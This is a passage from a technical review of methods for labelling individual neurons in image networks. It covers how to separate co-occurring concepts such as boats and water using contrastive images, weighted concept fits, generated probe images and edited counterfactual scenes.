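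It is an efficient way to estimate the score of one label, but it isn't designed to compare "boat" with "water". If SigLIP recognised every boat in the invented example, about 94% of the draws for "boat" would go to the 45 active images with a boat, and less than 1% to the 14 discordant images. The same sampling principle can be applied to the difference between two labels, with $\bar b_i$ for the presence of a boat and $\bar w_i$ for the presence of water:

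$$q_i \propto |\bar a_i (\bar b_i - \bar w_i)|$$

About half of the draws would then go to the 14 discordant images. Comparing the two labels would take fewer draws, but this couldn't change which label fits the collection better.

*Beyond Top Activations* found that even the best labelling methods reached correlations of only about 0.2. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, which both use language models, did no better than simpler methods. The paper attributes this partly to overly specific labels, which result from focusing on the most activating images. A label with a correlation of 0.2 predicts the neuron's activations poorly, but the score doesn't identify the cause. The label might name a co-occurring object, the neuron might be polysemantic, or no short phrase might describe it well.

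The choice of test images therefore matters as much as the score. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing labels on different images from those used to choose them, but if both sets come from the same source, boats will be on water in both. They cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT, in which neurons seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset and a completely different one on another. They suspect that looking only at the strongest activations contributed to this, but they also recommend confirming labels on several datasets.

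In the balanced version of the invented example, with 100 images of each kind and the same response rates, the correlation is 0.68 for "water" and 0.33 for "boat".

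## Comparing with similar images that leave the neuron quiet

A captioning model given only pictures of cats in cartons can't determine whether the cat or the carton activates the neuron. A picture of a cat on a sofa would help, because a neuron that responds to cartons should barely activate on it. Many probe datasets already contain such pictures. Researchers call an image contrastive if it resembles a top-activating image but activates the neuron only weakly.

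### Deleting the words that both sets share

Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, designed the method FALCON to use contrastive images. It works as follows:

1. Take the images that activate the neuron above a high threshold, and crop each one to the region responsible.
2. Use CLIP to find the five best-matching captions for each crop in LAION-400m, a very large collection of captioned images from the web.
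3. For each word and each image, take the similarity of the best-matching caption that contains the word, or 0 if none does. Average this over the images and keep the words that score above 0.08.
4. Find contrastive images, caption them without cropping, and delete every word that they also produce.

An image $x$ counts as contrastive if it meets two conditions:

$$a(x) < \mu \qquad \text{and} \qquad r(x) \cdot \bar r \ge 0.7$$

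Here $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation and $\mu$ is its average over the dataset. The vector $r(x)$ lists the activations of all the other neurons in the layer, and $\bar r$ is its average over the strongly activating images. A contrastive image therefore activates the rest of the layer in much the same way as the strongly activating images do. Such images can be hard to find if several neurons respond to cartons, because an image of a cat without a carton then differs in all of those activations.

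In the main example, the strongly activating images show komondors, which are white dogs with corded coats. The highest-scoring words were "white" (0.37), "dog" (0.30), "shaggy" (0.29), "coat" (0.26), "komondor" (0.20) and "corded" (0.16). The contrastive images also produced "dog" and "white", so FALCON deleted those two and kept the rest.

Deleting whole words is a crude correction. Suppose the captions containing "carton" have a similarity of 0.3 (an invented figure) to the contrastive images. If the same cut-off of 0.08 applies, FALCON keeps "carton" when the word appears for 26% of those images and deletes it at 27%. Bouanani and colleagues similarly object that a word can be partly relevant and that removing it may make the label less accurate.

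Kalibhat and colleagues showed crowd workers both sets of images for each of 115 neurons and asked them to choose the label that best described the first set but not the second. The workers chose FALCON's label 86.40% of the time, MILAN's 13.47% and Network Dissection's 0.12%. The test favours FALCON because it used the same two sets to pick its words, while the other methods didn't use the contrastive images. The test also doesn't measure how the neurons respond to new images.

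FALCON applies to only about 20% of neurons in the tested networks, because it requires more than ten images that activate a neuron above the threshold. Some of these neurons respond to things with no obvious connection, such as mushrooms and water towers. Kalibhat and colleagues therefore also label groups of neurons, using images that strongly activate every member. These images have more in common, but the label no longer describes any single neuron. For one pair of neurons, the search found no contrastive images.

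### Formulas, weighted sums and middling activations

Other methods use images beyond the few that activate a neuron most, but don't pair them. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection from single concepts to formulas of up to ten concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT. The search adds one concept at a time and keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU at each step. In a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of length ten. One neuron's label changed from "bullring" to a formula that covers sports fields in general but excludes football fields.

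NOT is the most relevant operator here because it uses images that share a concept with those that activate the neuron but don't activate it themselves. For example, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" describes a neuron that responds to water unless it is blue.

Formulas can also make a confounded label worse. In the invented example with 1,000 images, "boat AND water" has an IoU of 45/52 = 0.87, higher than either word alone, so the search would select a label that implies the water neuron needs a boat. La Rosa and colleagues warn that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially.

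Mu and Andreas also tested some formulas with crude image edits they call copy-and-paste examples. The neuron for non-blue water contributes strongly to the output "swimming hole". When they made the water in a picture blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", and several other networks made the same mistake. A neuron that contributes to "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed that network's prediction from "corridor" to "clean room".

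The formulas correctly predicted the effects of these edits, which is evidence for them. But blue water changes the input to every neuron in the layer, and networks without this particular neuron also switched to "grotto", so the changed prediction is weak evidence about any one neuron. Mu and Andreas themselves caution against treating the formulas as causal proof.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect the images that activate it most account for. They set each neuron in a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on ImageNet's validation images. On average, the top 15 images accounted for 0.258% of a neuron's total effect, and the top 100 for 1.522%.

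Their method, Linear Explanations, describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

$$a(x) \approx \sum_j w_j \, p(t_j \mid x)$$

Here $p(t_j \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ contains the concept $t_j$, taken from annotations or SigLIP. Oikarinen and Weng fit the weights to activations across the whole range and keep at most ten concepts. For one neuron, they found dog-like animals at lower activations and snow and skiing at high ones, while methods that use only the top images missed the animals. On held-out images, the predictions for the ResNet-50 had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect. Part of this gain comes from allowing several concepts instead of one.

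A weighted sum can separate correlated concepts, because each weight reflects what a concept adds to the others. But it still relies on discordant images. For the invented water neuron, with activations set to 1 or 0 and no constant term, least squares gives

$$0.50 \times \text{boat} + 0.42 \times \text{water}$$

on the original 1,000 images, and 0.20 × boat + 0.53 × water on the balanced collection with 100 images of each kind.

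Discordant images may be easier to find among middling activations. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a small network to tell squares, ovals and hearts apart. In about 60% of the training pictures, the position of the shape matched its type, with squares on the left. The six images that most activated the "square" output showed large squares but no sign of the link to position. Six images with outputs near zero included three other shapes on the left and two squares elsewhere. The other shapes on the left were a clue to the link, but six images are a small sample, and the experiment concerns a learned shortcut in an output neuron.

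### Proposing labels from two sets of images

Bouanani and colleagues apply contrastive images to individual neurons, without FALCON's minimum number of strong activations. Each top-activating image $x_k^+$ gets its own partner, which is the most similar image among those that activate the neuron less than average:

$$x_k^- = \arg\max_{x:\; a(x) < \mu} \; \phi(x_k^+) \cdot \phi(x)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the CLIP vector of image $x$, scaled to length 1. A photo of a cat in a carton might be paired with one of a cat on a sofa if the neuron detects cartons, or with one of an empty carton if it detects cats.

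The pairs are first used to propose labels. A vision-language model receives a grid of nine top-activating images and a grid of their nine partners. It is prompted for three concepts, of at most four words each, that appear in every image of the first grid and in none of the second.

Bouanani and colleagues tried this on 200 features of a sparse autoencoder, producing 600 labels. On average, 529 were unique, compared with 390 when the model saw only the top-activating images. Unique labels aren't necessarily more accurate, but the new labels also predicted the activations better. The improvement was significant for all but one of the vision-language models tested, and the largest gain in correlation was over 18%. For one feature, the top images showed women in varied settings, and the similar images that left it quiet mostly showed men. When the model saw both sets, its labels consistently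 named women. When it saw only the top images, it also proposed labels for what the people were doing.

### Subtracting the shared direction

The second part of the method, Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP), chooses among the candidate labels. It extends SemanticLens, which averages the CLIP vectors of the top images. Before averaging, CSP removes some or all of what each image shares with its partner:

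$$v_k(\gamma) = \phi(x_k^+) - \gamma \, \big(\phi(x_k^+) \cdot \phi(x_k^-)\big) \, \phi(x_k^-)$$

$\gamma$ sets the strength of the subtraction. At 0 nothing changes, and at 1 the result is perpendicular to the partner's vector. CSP then sums the results, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and selects the label whose text vector best matches the sum.

The two-part model from the carton example shows the effect. Let the top image have the vector $\alpha c + \beta f$, with $c$ for the carton and $f$ for the cat, and let the partner show only a cat, so its vector is $f$. If $c \cdot f = \rho$, the overlap between the two images is $\alpha\rho + \beta$, and

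$$v(\gamma) = \alpha c + \beta f - \gamma(\alpha\rho + \beta) f = \alpha c + (1-\gamma)\beta f - \gamma \alpha \rho f$$

The paper's equation omits the factor $\alpha$ from the last term. The factor belongs there because the term comes from the overlap between $\alpha c$ and $f$.

With $\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0$, as before, the labels score as follows:

| Strength $\gamma$ | "cat" | "carton" | "cat in a carton" |
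|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.42 |

"Carton" scores higher than "cat" once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.25. If the vocabulary also contains "cat in a carton", $\gamma$ must exceed about 0.69 for the right label to score highest.

The subtraction lowers the score for "carton" when the two concepts overlap. At $\gamma = 1$, the score is $\alpha(1 - \rho^2)$, a loss of 25% if $\rho$ is 0.5 and 64% if $\rho$ is 0.8.

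### How much the labels improve

Bouanani and colleagues compared CSP with three other methods on 200 neurons from each of four networks: a ResNet-50, a ResNet-101 and two sparse autoencoders trained on a CLIP model. For each neuron, they used 30 top-activating images and 30 partners from ImageNet's validation set. The table shows averages over the four networks, with the class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, as candidate labels. The first score is the neuron's activation on images generated from the label, divided by its maximum activation on the probe images.

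| Method | Activation on generated images | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 35.7% | 0.81 | 0.233 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38.5% | 0.84 | 0.237 |
| Linear Explanations | 37.1% | 0.87 | 0.276 |
| CSP, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 39.5% | 0.85 | 0.244 |
| CSP, $\gamma = 1$ | 40.9% | 0.87 | 0.242 |

The researchers also repeated the comparison after adding labels proposed by a vision-language model. Over all the vocabularies, the average activation on generated images was about 43% of the maximum for CSP at full strength, compared with 38% for SemanticLens and 41% for CLIP-Dissect. CSP's relative gains over the two methods were 14.02% and 6.00%, respectively.

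Linear Explanations kept the highest correlation throughout. This is unsurprising because it fits its concepts to the whole range of activations, while CSP starts from the 30 strongest.

Varying $\gamma$ alone gives the best evidence that the subtraction itself helps. For the ResNet-50, the activation on generated images rose steadily from 28.2% at $\gamma = 0$ to 34.4% at $\gamma = 1$. A simpler method, which subtracts each label's similarity to the contrastive images from its similarity to the top ones, reached only 29.6%. Bouanani and colleagues describe this method as a soft stand-in for FALCON, which they didn't test directly. One likely reason it did worse is that it subtracts a fixed amount. In the carton example it would leave $0.6c - 0.2f$, so labels would score higher for being unlike cats.

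The contrastive prompts added less. Across the labelling methods, adding labels proposed from the top images alone raised activation on generated images by 8.01%, and adding labels proposed from both sets raised it by 10.26%. So most of this gain came from a richer vocabulary.

These averages don't show how often CSP corrects a confounded label, because generated images of boats usually include water too. Individual neurons are more informative. Other methods labelled the spiderweb neuron "spider" or "garden spider", while CSP labelled it "spider web". The contrastive images for this neuron, which by construction activated it less than average, showed arachnids and insects without webs. These images and the top-activating image of a web without a spider both support the label "spider web". Images generated from that label also activated the neuron strongly, while images generated from the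 spider labels did not.

The evidence for "thatch palm" is less complete. The contrastive images apparently helped CSP discount the outdoor scenery that led SemanticLens to label the neuron "resort area". But Linear Explanations labelled it "palm", and the contrast with scenery can't show whether the neuron responds more strongly to thatch palms than to other palms. Testing that would require pictures of several kinds of palm.

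In another case, only the contrastive prompts produced the better label. When the extra candidates came from the top images alone, CSP labelled a neuron "animals in snow", and images generated from that label activated the neuron at 0.73 of its maximum. When the candidates came from both sets of images, they included "snow-covered ground". CSP chose that label, and images generated from it reached 0.93.

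### When the subtraction removes too much

One neuron in a sparse autoencoder responds to elephants, and the methods that use only top-activating images labelled it correctly. Its contrastive images showed other animals from the same habitat. At full strength, CSP subtracted so much of what elephants share with other animals that it chose the label "elephant_tree", which is a plant. At $\gamma = 0.5$, it chose "african_elephant".

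The same mechanism could turn a correct "cat" into "carton". Suppose a neuron responds to cats, and its top-activating images show cats in cartons, with the same vector, $0.6c + 0.8f$. The best partner would be an empty carton, whose similarity to the top image is 0.6. But suppose the dataset also has a plain picture of a rabbit, and CLIP's directions for rabbits and cats have a similarity of 0.8 (an invented figure). The rabbit's similarity to the top image is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so it becomes the partner instead. Full subtraction lowers the score for "cat" to 0.8 − 0.64 × 0.8 = 0.29 and leaves "carton" at 0.6. The label is still wrong at $\gamma = 0.5$, where "cat" scores 0.54.

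Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with neurons that respond only when both concepts are present. If a neuron responds only to cats in cartons, its contrastive images may show cats alone, and the subtraction would then leave "carton", which is half of the correct label.

A partner can also contain a faint version of the neuron's own concept, because the rule only requires its activation to be below average. If a water neuron responds weakly to a puddle, a picture with a puddle could become the partner of a harbour scene. CSP would then subtract some of the water and leave the boats.

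The difficulty of choosing $\gamma$ was clearest in a study of skin lesions. Bouanani and colleagues used about 25,000 close-up images to label 64 features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of a CLIP model for dermatology. These images look very alike, and the average similarity between the top-activating and contrastive sets was 0.96. For a pair of images with that similarity, full subtraction leaves a vector $\sqrt{1 - 0.96^2} = 0.28$ times as long as the original. Subtracting the shared part may also remove much of what the neuron responds to.

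With only the eight diagnoses as candidate labels, CSP at full strength had the lowest correlation of all the methods, 0.12, compared with 0.21 for CLIP-Dissect. After the researchers added labels that GPT-5.2 had proposed from both sets of images, CSP at $\gamma = 0.5$ had the highest correlation, 0.25, compared with 0.23 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.22 for CSP at full strength. This lead is weak evidence that CSP is the better method here, because the standard errors are about 0.02 and there are only 64 neurons.

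One neuron from the study shows how contrastive images can change a label. Several methods labelled it "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the pictures were taken. The contrastive images were taken the same way, so the technique couldn't explain why they left the neuron quiet. CSP chose "longitudinal nail streaks" instead. No dermatologist checked the labels, and Bouanani and colleagues say experts need to assess whether such labels are useful in practice.

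### When the dataset has no suitable image

Suppose a neuron responds to grass, and every cow in the probe images stands on grass. To rule out the label "cow", a contrastive image would have to show a cow without grass, and the probe images include none.

The search still returns a partner, perhaps a horse on sand. Subtracting the horse may remove enough of what cows and horses have in common for "grass" to score highest, but this would be luck. If every grassy image also contains a cow, a cow neuron and a grass neuron could have the same top-activating images and the same partners, and CSP would give both the same label at any value of $\gamma$.

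CSP gives no warning when this happens, so researchers should look at the partners before trusting a label. If no partner shows the suspected companion without the labelled concept, the comparison hasn't tested whether the neuron responds to the companion instead. Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge that sparse or specialised datasets may lack good contrastive images, and suggest generating the missing ones.

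## Generating new probe images from text

A text-to-image generator may be able to produce the discordant images that a probe dataset lacks. A researcher can ask for a cow on sand, a boat on a trailer or an empty lake, run the images through the network, and see which ones activate the neuron.

Describe-and-Dissect also generates images, but only to choose between candidate labels, and CoSy does so only to test a finished label. LINE (Zaigrajew et al.) uses generated images to search for the label.

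### How LINE searches for a label

LINE labels one neuron at a time and needs only the neuron's activations, not the network's weights:

1. Start with the 1,000 class names of ImageNet and average the neuron's activation over 50 photographs of each class. Put the five highest-scoring classes and five random ones on a scoreboard, then score these ten again on generated images.
2. Show the scoreboard to a language model (Llama 3.1 8B) and ask for one new concept of one to three words, related to the highest-scoring concepts.
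3. Generate five images of the new concept with SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion.
4. Run the images through the network and use the neuron's mean activation as the concept's score.
5. Add the concept to the scoreboard and repeat from step 2, ten times in all.
6. Ask the language model to summarise the top three concepts in one more concept, score that too, and return the highest-scoring concept on the board.

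Zaigrajew and colleagues use the mean activation because AUC requires control images and often reaches its maximum, where it no longer distinguishes good candidates from better ones.

The paper reports the full search for a label for neuron 1255 in a ResNet50 trained on Places365. The best starting label was "pool table" (0.88), followed by "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). The language model guessed that flat surfaces might matter, but "flat surface" scored only 0.11. Its third proposal, "weightlifting", scored 1.46 and became the label. None of the next seven proposals scored above 0.72, and two of them repeated earlier concepts. The summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66.

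"Weightlifting" is clearly a better label than "pool table", but the trace doesn't show what in the weightlifting pictures activates the neuron. They probably show a person, some weights and a gym. Dumbbells and barbells scored less than half as much, so the person or the room may matter more than the weights. The network was trained to classify scenes, which makes the room a plausible candidate. LINE didn't generate pictures of someone lifting weights in a field or of a gym without weights, which would help to settle this.

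This is a general limitation of searching for the highest activation. If a neuron responds to water, a picture of a boat on a trailer should score close to zero. That score would be very informative, but the language model has little reason to propose such a picture because it is told to stay close to high-scoring concepts. In the summary step, it is asked what the top concepts have that lower-scoring ones lack, but it sees only the top three. The "lower-scoring" concept for neuron 1255 was therefore "dumbbell", and the contrast with it put "table" in "table-based exercise".

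### What the scores show

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested 100 neurons in each of six networks, and the table shows averages over all six. AUC and MAD come from CoSy. The correlation is between each neuron's activations on real photographs and the photographs' SigLIP similarity to the label. The paper reports correlations multiplied by ten, so its 0.47 for LINE is 0.047 here.

| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
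|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE, best starting class name only | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| LINE, top three concepts joined by "and" | 0.96 | 3.86 | 0.072 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |

The language model supplied the final label for 25% of the neurons on average, and the rest kept an ImageNet class name. Its proposals raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 but barely changed the correlation. In three of the six networks, the starting class names alone had a higher correlation than the final labels. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to their score, which is closely related to AUC and MAD. A concept can activate a neuron strongly in five generated pictures and still be a poor predictor of the neuron's response to thousands of photographs.

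Describe-and-Dissect had higher correlations than LINE in both networks trained on Places365, and a bug in its code lowered its results for two of the other four networks. All the correlations in the table are very low. Oikarinen and Weng reported 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect in a similar test, so the absolute values seem to depend on the set-up and the ranking is more informative. Joining three concepts raised LINE's correlation by about half, which suggests that a single label often leaves out much of what a neuron responds to.

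### Objects that nobody asked for

The prompt "a boat" doesn't specify the surroundings, so the generator fills them in from patterns in its training images. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives examples of such additions, including oranges in a bowl of apples and a rider on a horse. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) has a test set of prompts with co-occurring objects to suppress, such as the tent in a camping scene or the fence beside a giraffe.

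These examples don't show how often image generators add objects that the prompt didn't mention. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) describes a way to measure this by generating three images of each of 100 random objects, captioning them, and counting the objects that appear in the captions but not in the prompt. The same count would help check any label that came from generated images. If 45 of 50 images generated for "boat" contain water, a neuron's activations on them are evidence of how it responds to boats on water, not to boats alone.

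The invented water neuron, with its response rates of 94% for boats on water, 33% for water only and 0% for boats only, shows how much this matters. Suppose the generator puts a boat in one-tenth of its pictures of water and puts water in a share $w$ of its pictures of boats. If the score is the share of pictures that activate the neuron, then

$$s(\text{boat}) = 0.94\,w \qquad s(\text{water}) = 0.1 \times 0.94 + 0.9 \times 0.33 = 0.39$$

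"Boat" scores higher once $w$ exceeds 0.42, so a generator that puts water under most of its boats would give this neuron the same wrong label as the photographs did.

LINE's prompts do little to prevent this. They all have the form "A realistic photo of a {concept}, {angle}, {lighting}", with four possible angles and three kinds of lighting, but they don't vary the setting. An extreme close-up might cut out the water, and studio lighting might move the boat indoors, but an aerial view would probably add more water.

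A result from a different ResNet50 may be an example of this problem. For the class "seat belt", Zaigrajew and colleagues examined five neurons already known to respond to something other than the seat belt. LINE labelled three of them "car mirror". DEXTER, which optimises a text prompt to activate the neuron, labelled the same three "field", "railway" and "park". Pictures of car mirrors often include part of the car and some scenery, so LINE's label could be correct, or it could name an object that often appears alongside what the neurons respond to. Testing the neurons on images of a car mirror on a plain table and of a park without a car would help to show which is true.

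### Can a generator draw the unusual combination?

A more specific prompt can describe the missing combination, but the same learned patterns can keep the generator from producing it. *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) reports that generators often fail when a prompt combines concepts in a way that conflicts with their training data.

Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, measured how much worse image generators do on pairs of concepts that rarely appear together. They matched each of 113 rare pairs with a common pair, and a vision-language model scored the generated images from 0 to 1 on whether both concepts were present and correctly related. Ten open generators scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on the common pairs and between 0.80 and 0.90 on the rare ones. The rare-pair scores are still fairly high, which is encouraging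 for generating probe images of unusual combinations, such as a cow on sand.

However, the test checks only that the requested things appear. A picture of a boat on a trailer could get full marks even with a lake in the background.

Asking for the companion to be absent seems less reliable. In 2023, *ASPIRE* (2023) noted that "a dog sled without a dog" often still produced the dog. Newer generators have the same problem. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, generated pairs of images from prompts that either requested or excluded a concept, such as a lamp on a desk. For each pair, they calculated

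$$\text{sensitivity} = R^+ - R^-$$

where $R^+$ and $R^-$ are automatic scores for the concept's presence under the two prompts. A generator that always followed the prompt would score 1. Three open generators scored below 0.04, and two commercial ones scored about 0.09.

These averages probably make the generators look worse than they are, because the difference is also small when the concept is faint in both images or the scoring models are unsure. The classified cases are easier to interpret. Depending on the generator, the concept was clearly present under both prompts in 8–19% of cases and only partly suppressed in another 9–25%. In most of the remaining cases, the concept was too faint to classify.

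*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that exclude a property or relation but still require every named object to appear. Nine of eleven generators did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. For colours, accuracy fell from 85.0% for prompts such as "a red cup" to 31.3% for prompts such as "a non-red cup". Across the benchmark, for 41.5% of the failed statements, the image showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out.

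The benchmarks used different generators and scoring rules, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. None tested SDXL, the generator LINE uses, or measured how often a plain prompt for a boat adds water. Still, their results together suggest describing what should be in the picture instead of what shouldn't. For example, "a boat on a trailer in a car park" is likely to work better than "a boat without water".

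Many generators also accept a negative prompt, a separate list of things to leave out. This may help, but when *Translation of Text Embedding via Delta Vector to Suppress Strongly Entangled Content* (2025) compared several methods, negative prompts came second and still didn't remove the unwanted content completely. Rewording seems to help only a little. Lei and colleagues tested prompts that contradicted the laws of nature, and replacing the names of objects and properties with descriptions raised the ten open generators' scores by only 0.01 to 0.09.

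### When the search and the test share a generator

LINE chooses labels by their activations on SDXL images, and CoSy scores the labels on SDXL images too. A label could therefore do well partly because it suits SDXL's way of drawing things. Zaigrajew and colleagues checked this by running LINE with another generator, FLUX.1, while CoSy kept using SDXL:

| Generator in LINE | AUC | MAD | Correlation on photographs |
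|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |

The AUC fell in all six networks, while the average correlation, which involves no generated images, hardly changed. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that the choice of generator matters only when the test uses the same generator. The effect is small, as LINE's lead over CLIP-Dissect in AUC shrinks from 0.11 to 0.09, so the shared generator explains about a fifth of the original lead.

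Changing the generator doesn't test for co-occurrence, though. SDXL and FLUX.1 probably both tend to draw boats on water, so a confounded label could get a high AUC with either.

### Unfamiliar images and specialised fields

A network trained on photographs may respond differently to generated images, especially strange ones. If a neuron stays inactive on a generated image of a boat in a car park, the reason could be the missing water or something unnatural in the image.

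Kopf and colleagues found similar responses to photographs and generated images, but they generated the images from ordinary class names, so the result may not extend to unusual combinations. They also compared five prompt wordings and two generators, using CLIP to measure how closely the generated images resembled ImageNet photographs of the same class. The most detailed prompt with SDXL scored highest. This criterion is risky for separating concepts. A boat on water resembles ImageNet's boats more closely than a boat in a car park does, so the measure will tend to favour prompts and generators that reproduce the usual co-occurrences.

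Some concepts are also hard to draw. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that with abstract concepts, changes in lighting and angle often overshadowed the concept itself. They mention "weighted axis", one of the proposals for neuron 1255, as an abstract concept that the generator failed to depict, so the proposal's low score of 0.16 is weak evidence against it.

Zaigrajew and colleagues expect a lack of good image and text generators to limit LINE in medicine and satellite imaging, although they didn't test this. To test whether the dermatology neuron from the previous section responds to "longitudinal nail streaks" or "trichoscopic close-up", a researcher would need a generator that could draw streaked nails as they look in an ordinary photograph, and close-ups of healthy skin or hair. If it drew the streaks wrongly, the neuron might stay inactive, and someone without medical training wouldn't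 know why.

### A prompt set that separates two concepts

To separate "boat" from "water", a prompt set needs all four combinations, including the two that photographs rarely show. Each setting should appear both with and without a boat:

| | With water | Without water |
|---|---|---|
| **Boat** | a boat on a mountain lake; a boat in a flooded field | a boat on a trailer in a car park; a boat in a museum hall |
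| **No boat** | a mountain lake; a flooded field | an empty trailer in a car park; an empty museum hall |

Using several settings makes the trailer less likely to become a new co-occurring object, and the picture of an empty trailer shows whether the trailer activates the neuron by itself.

Datasets for studying learned shortcuts use similar combinations. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) describes Spawrious, a set of generated images of four dog breeds in six kinds of location. Spawrious deliberately links breeds to locations, whereas a set for labelling neurons should show each object equally often in each setting. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) places each bird in its training images against two water and two land backgrounds, such as an ocean, a misty lake, a rocky mountain and a forest floor. A language model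 can suggest further settings. *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation* (2023) used ChatGPT to list uncommon backgrounds for each class.

The generator, angles and lighting should be the same for all four combinations. Otherwise, a difference in activation could come from the style of the pictures.

Someone must then check each picture and sort it by what it shows, not by its prompt. A picture of a boat on a trailer with a lake behind it belongs with the pictures of boats and water. Software can do some of this work, but the wording of the question affects its answers. When Elfatairy and colleagues phrased questions about excluded properties negatively, the answers of all eight vision-language models they tested matched human judgements less well. It is therefore safer to ask "Is there water in this picture?" than "Is this picture free of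 water?"

LINE uses five pictures for each concept, but five for each combination would be too few. If a neuron is inactive on all five pictures of boats without water, its true activation rate on such pictures could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. If it is inactive on all of 50 pictures, that limit falls to about 6%. This calculation assumes that the pictures are independent, so 50 near-copies of one boat in one car park would be much weaker evidence.

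The set should also show the object in an unusual setting that keeps the co-occurring object, such as a boat in a flooded field. If the neuron is active there but inactive on boats in car parks and museum halls, the missing water is a more likely explanation for the inactivity than the strangeness of the pictures.

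## Editing one thing at a time

Two generated images usually differ in more ways than their prompts do. The prompts "a boat on a mountain lake" and "a mountain lake" produce different lakes, with different light and shores, and any of these differences could change a neuron's activation. An image-editing model instead changes an existing image according to an instruction and leaves most of it the same. The original and edited images form a counterfactual pair, which differs in only one concept, as far as the editing allows.

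### Four versions of one scene

One pair isn't enough to separate "boat" from "water". A researcher needs four versions of each scene, with both concepts, with each one alone and with neither. The following mean activations over a set of scenes are invented:

| | Boat | No boat |
|---|---|---|
| **Water** | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| **No water** | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Let $a_{bw}$, $a_w$, $a_b$ and $a_0$ be the means for both concepts, water only, boat only and neither. The effect of water is the average change in activation from adding water, once with a boat in the scene and once without:

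$$E_{\text{water}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{bw} - a_b) + (a_w - a_0)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(6.8 + 5.8) = 6.3$$

The effect of the boat is calculated in the same way:

$$E_{\text{boat}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{bw} - a_w) + (a_b - a_0)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.5 + 0.5) = 1.0$$

The interaction is the difference between what water adds when there is a boat and what it adds when there isn't:

$$I = (a_{bw} - a_b) - (a_w - a_0) = 6.8 - 5.8 = 1.0$$

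Water matters about six times as much as the boat here, so "water" is the better label. The next table shows what the four kinds of neuron described earlier would give if each had an activation of 8 when active and 1 otherwise:

| The neuron responds to | Both | Water only | Boat only | Neither | Effect of water | Effect of boat | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
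| Boats | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Boats only when on water | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Either one | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | −7 |

A neuron that fires only when both concepts are present and a neuron that fires when either is present have the same average effect for each concept. Only the interaction between the concepts distinguishes the two neurons, and calculating it requires all four versions of the image: with both concepts, with each one alone, and with neither.

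An interaction can also arise because many layers replace negative numbers with 0. Suppose a neuron adds 3 for a boat and 3 for water, subtracts 4 from the total, and replaces a negative result with 0. Its activation is 2 when both are present and 0 in the other three versions, so it seems to require both, although it only adds up the evidence for each. "Boats on water" still describes when this neuron is active, but a picture with a lot of water might activate it without a boat. Researchers should therefore vary the amount of each concept before concluding that both are necessary.

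Comparing versions of the same scene also reduces the number of pictures needed. Suppose activations vary between scenes with a standard deviation of 3, while the change from removing the boat varies with a standard deviation of 1 (both figures are invented). With 20 scenes, the standard error of the average change is $1/\sqrt{20} = 0.22$. With 20 pictures of boats on water and 20 unrelated pictures of water, it is $3\sqrt{2/20} = 0.95$. A difference of 1.5 would be clear with the edited scenes but could easily be due to chance with the unrelated pictures.

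### Removing only the labelled object

Zaigrajew and colleagues used half of this design to check labels from LINE, their method that uses generated images to search for a neuron's label. They took photographs that strongly activated a neuron in a ResNet50, had an editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, remove the labelled object, and measured the activation again. Removing a volcano brought the activation of the "volcano" neuron to nearly zero, and removing a steam train did the same for the "steam train" neuron. For a third neuron, removing or altering a barometer lowered the activation.

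These results show that the neurons depend on something the editor changed, which a high score on photographs can't show. They don't establish that the neurons respond to the named objects. If the editor removed the smoke along with the steam train, for example, the neuron could be responding to the smoke. Removing the smoke and keeping the train would test this.

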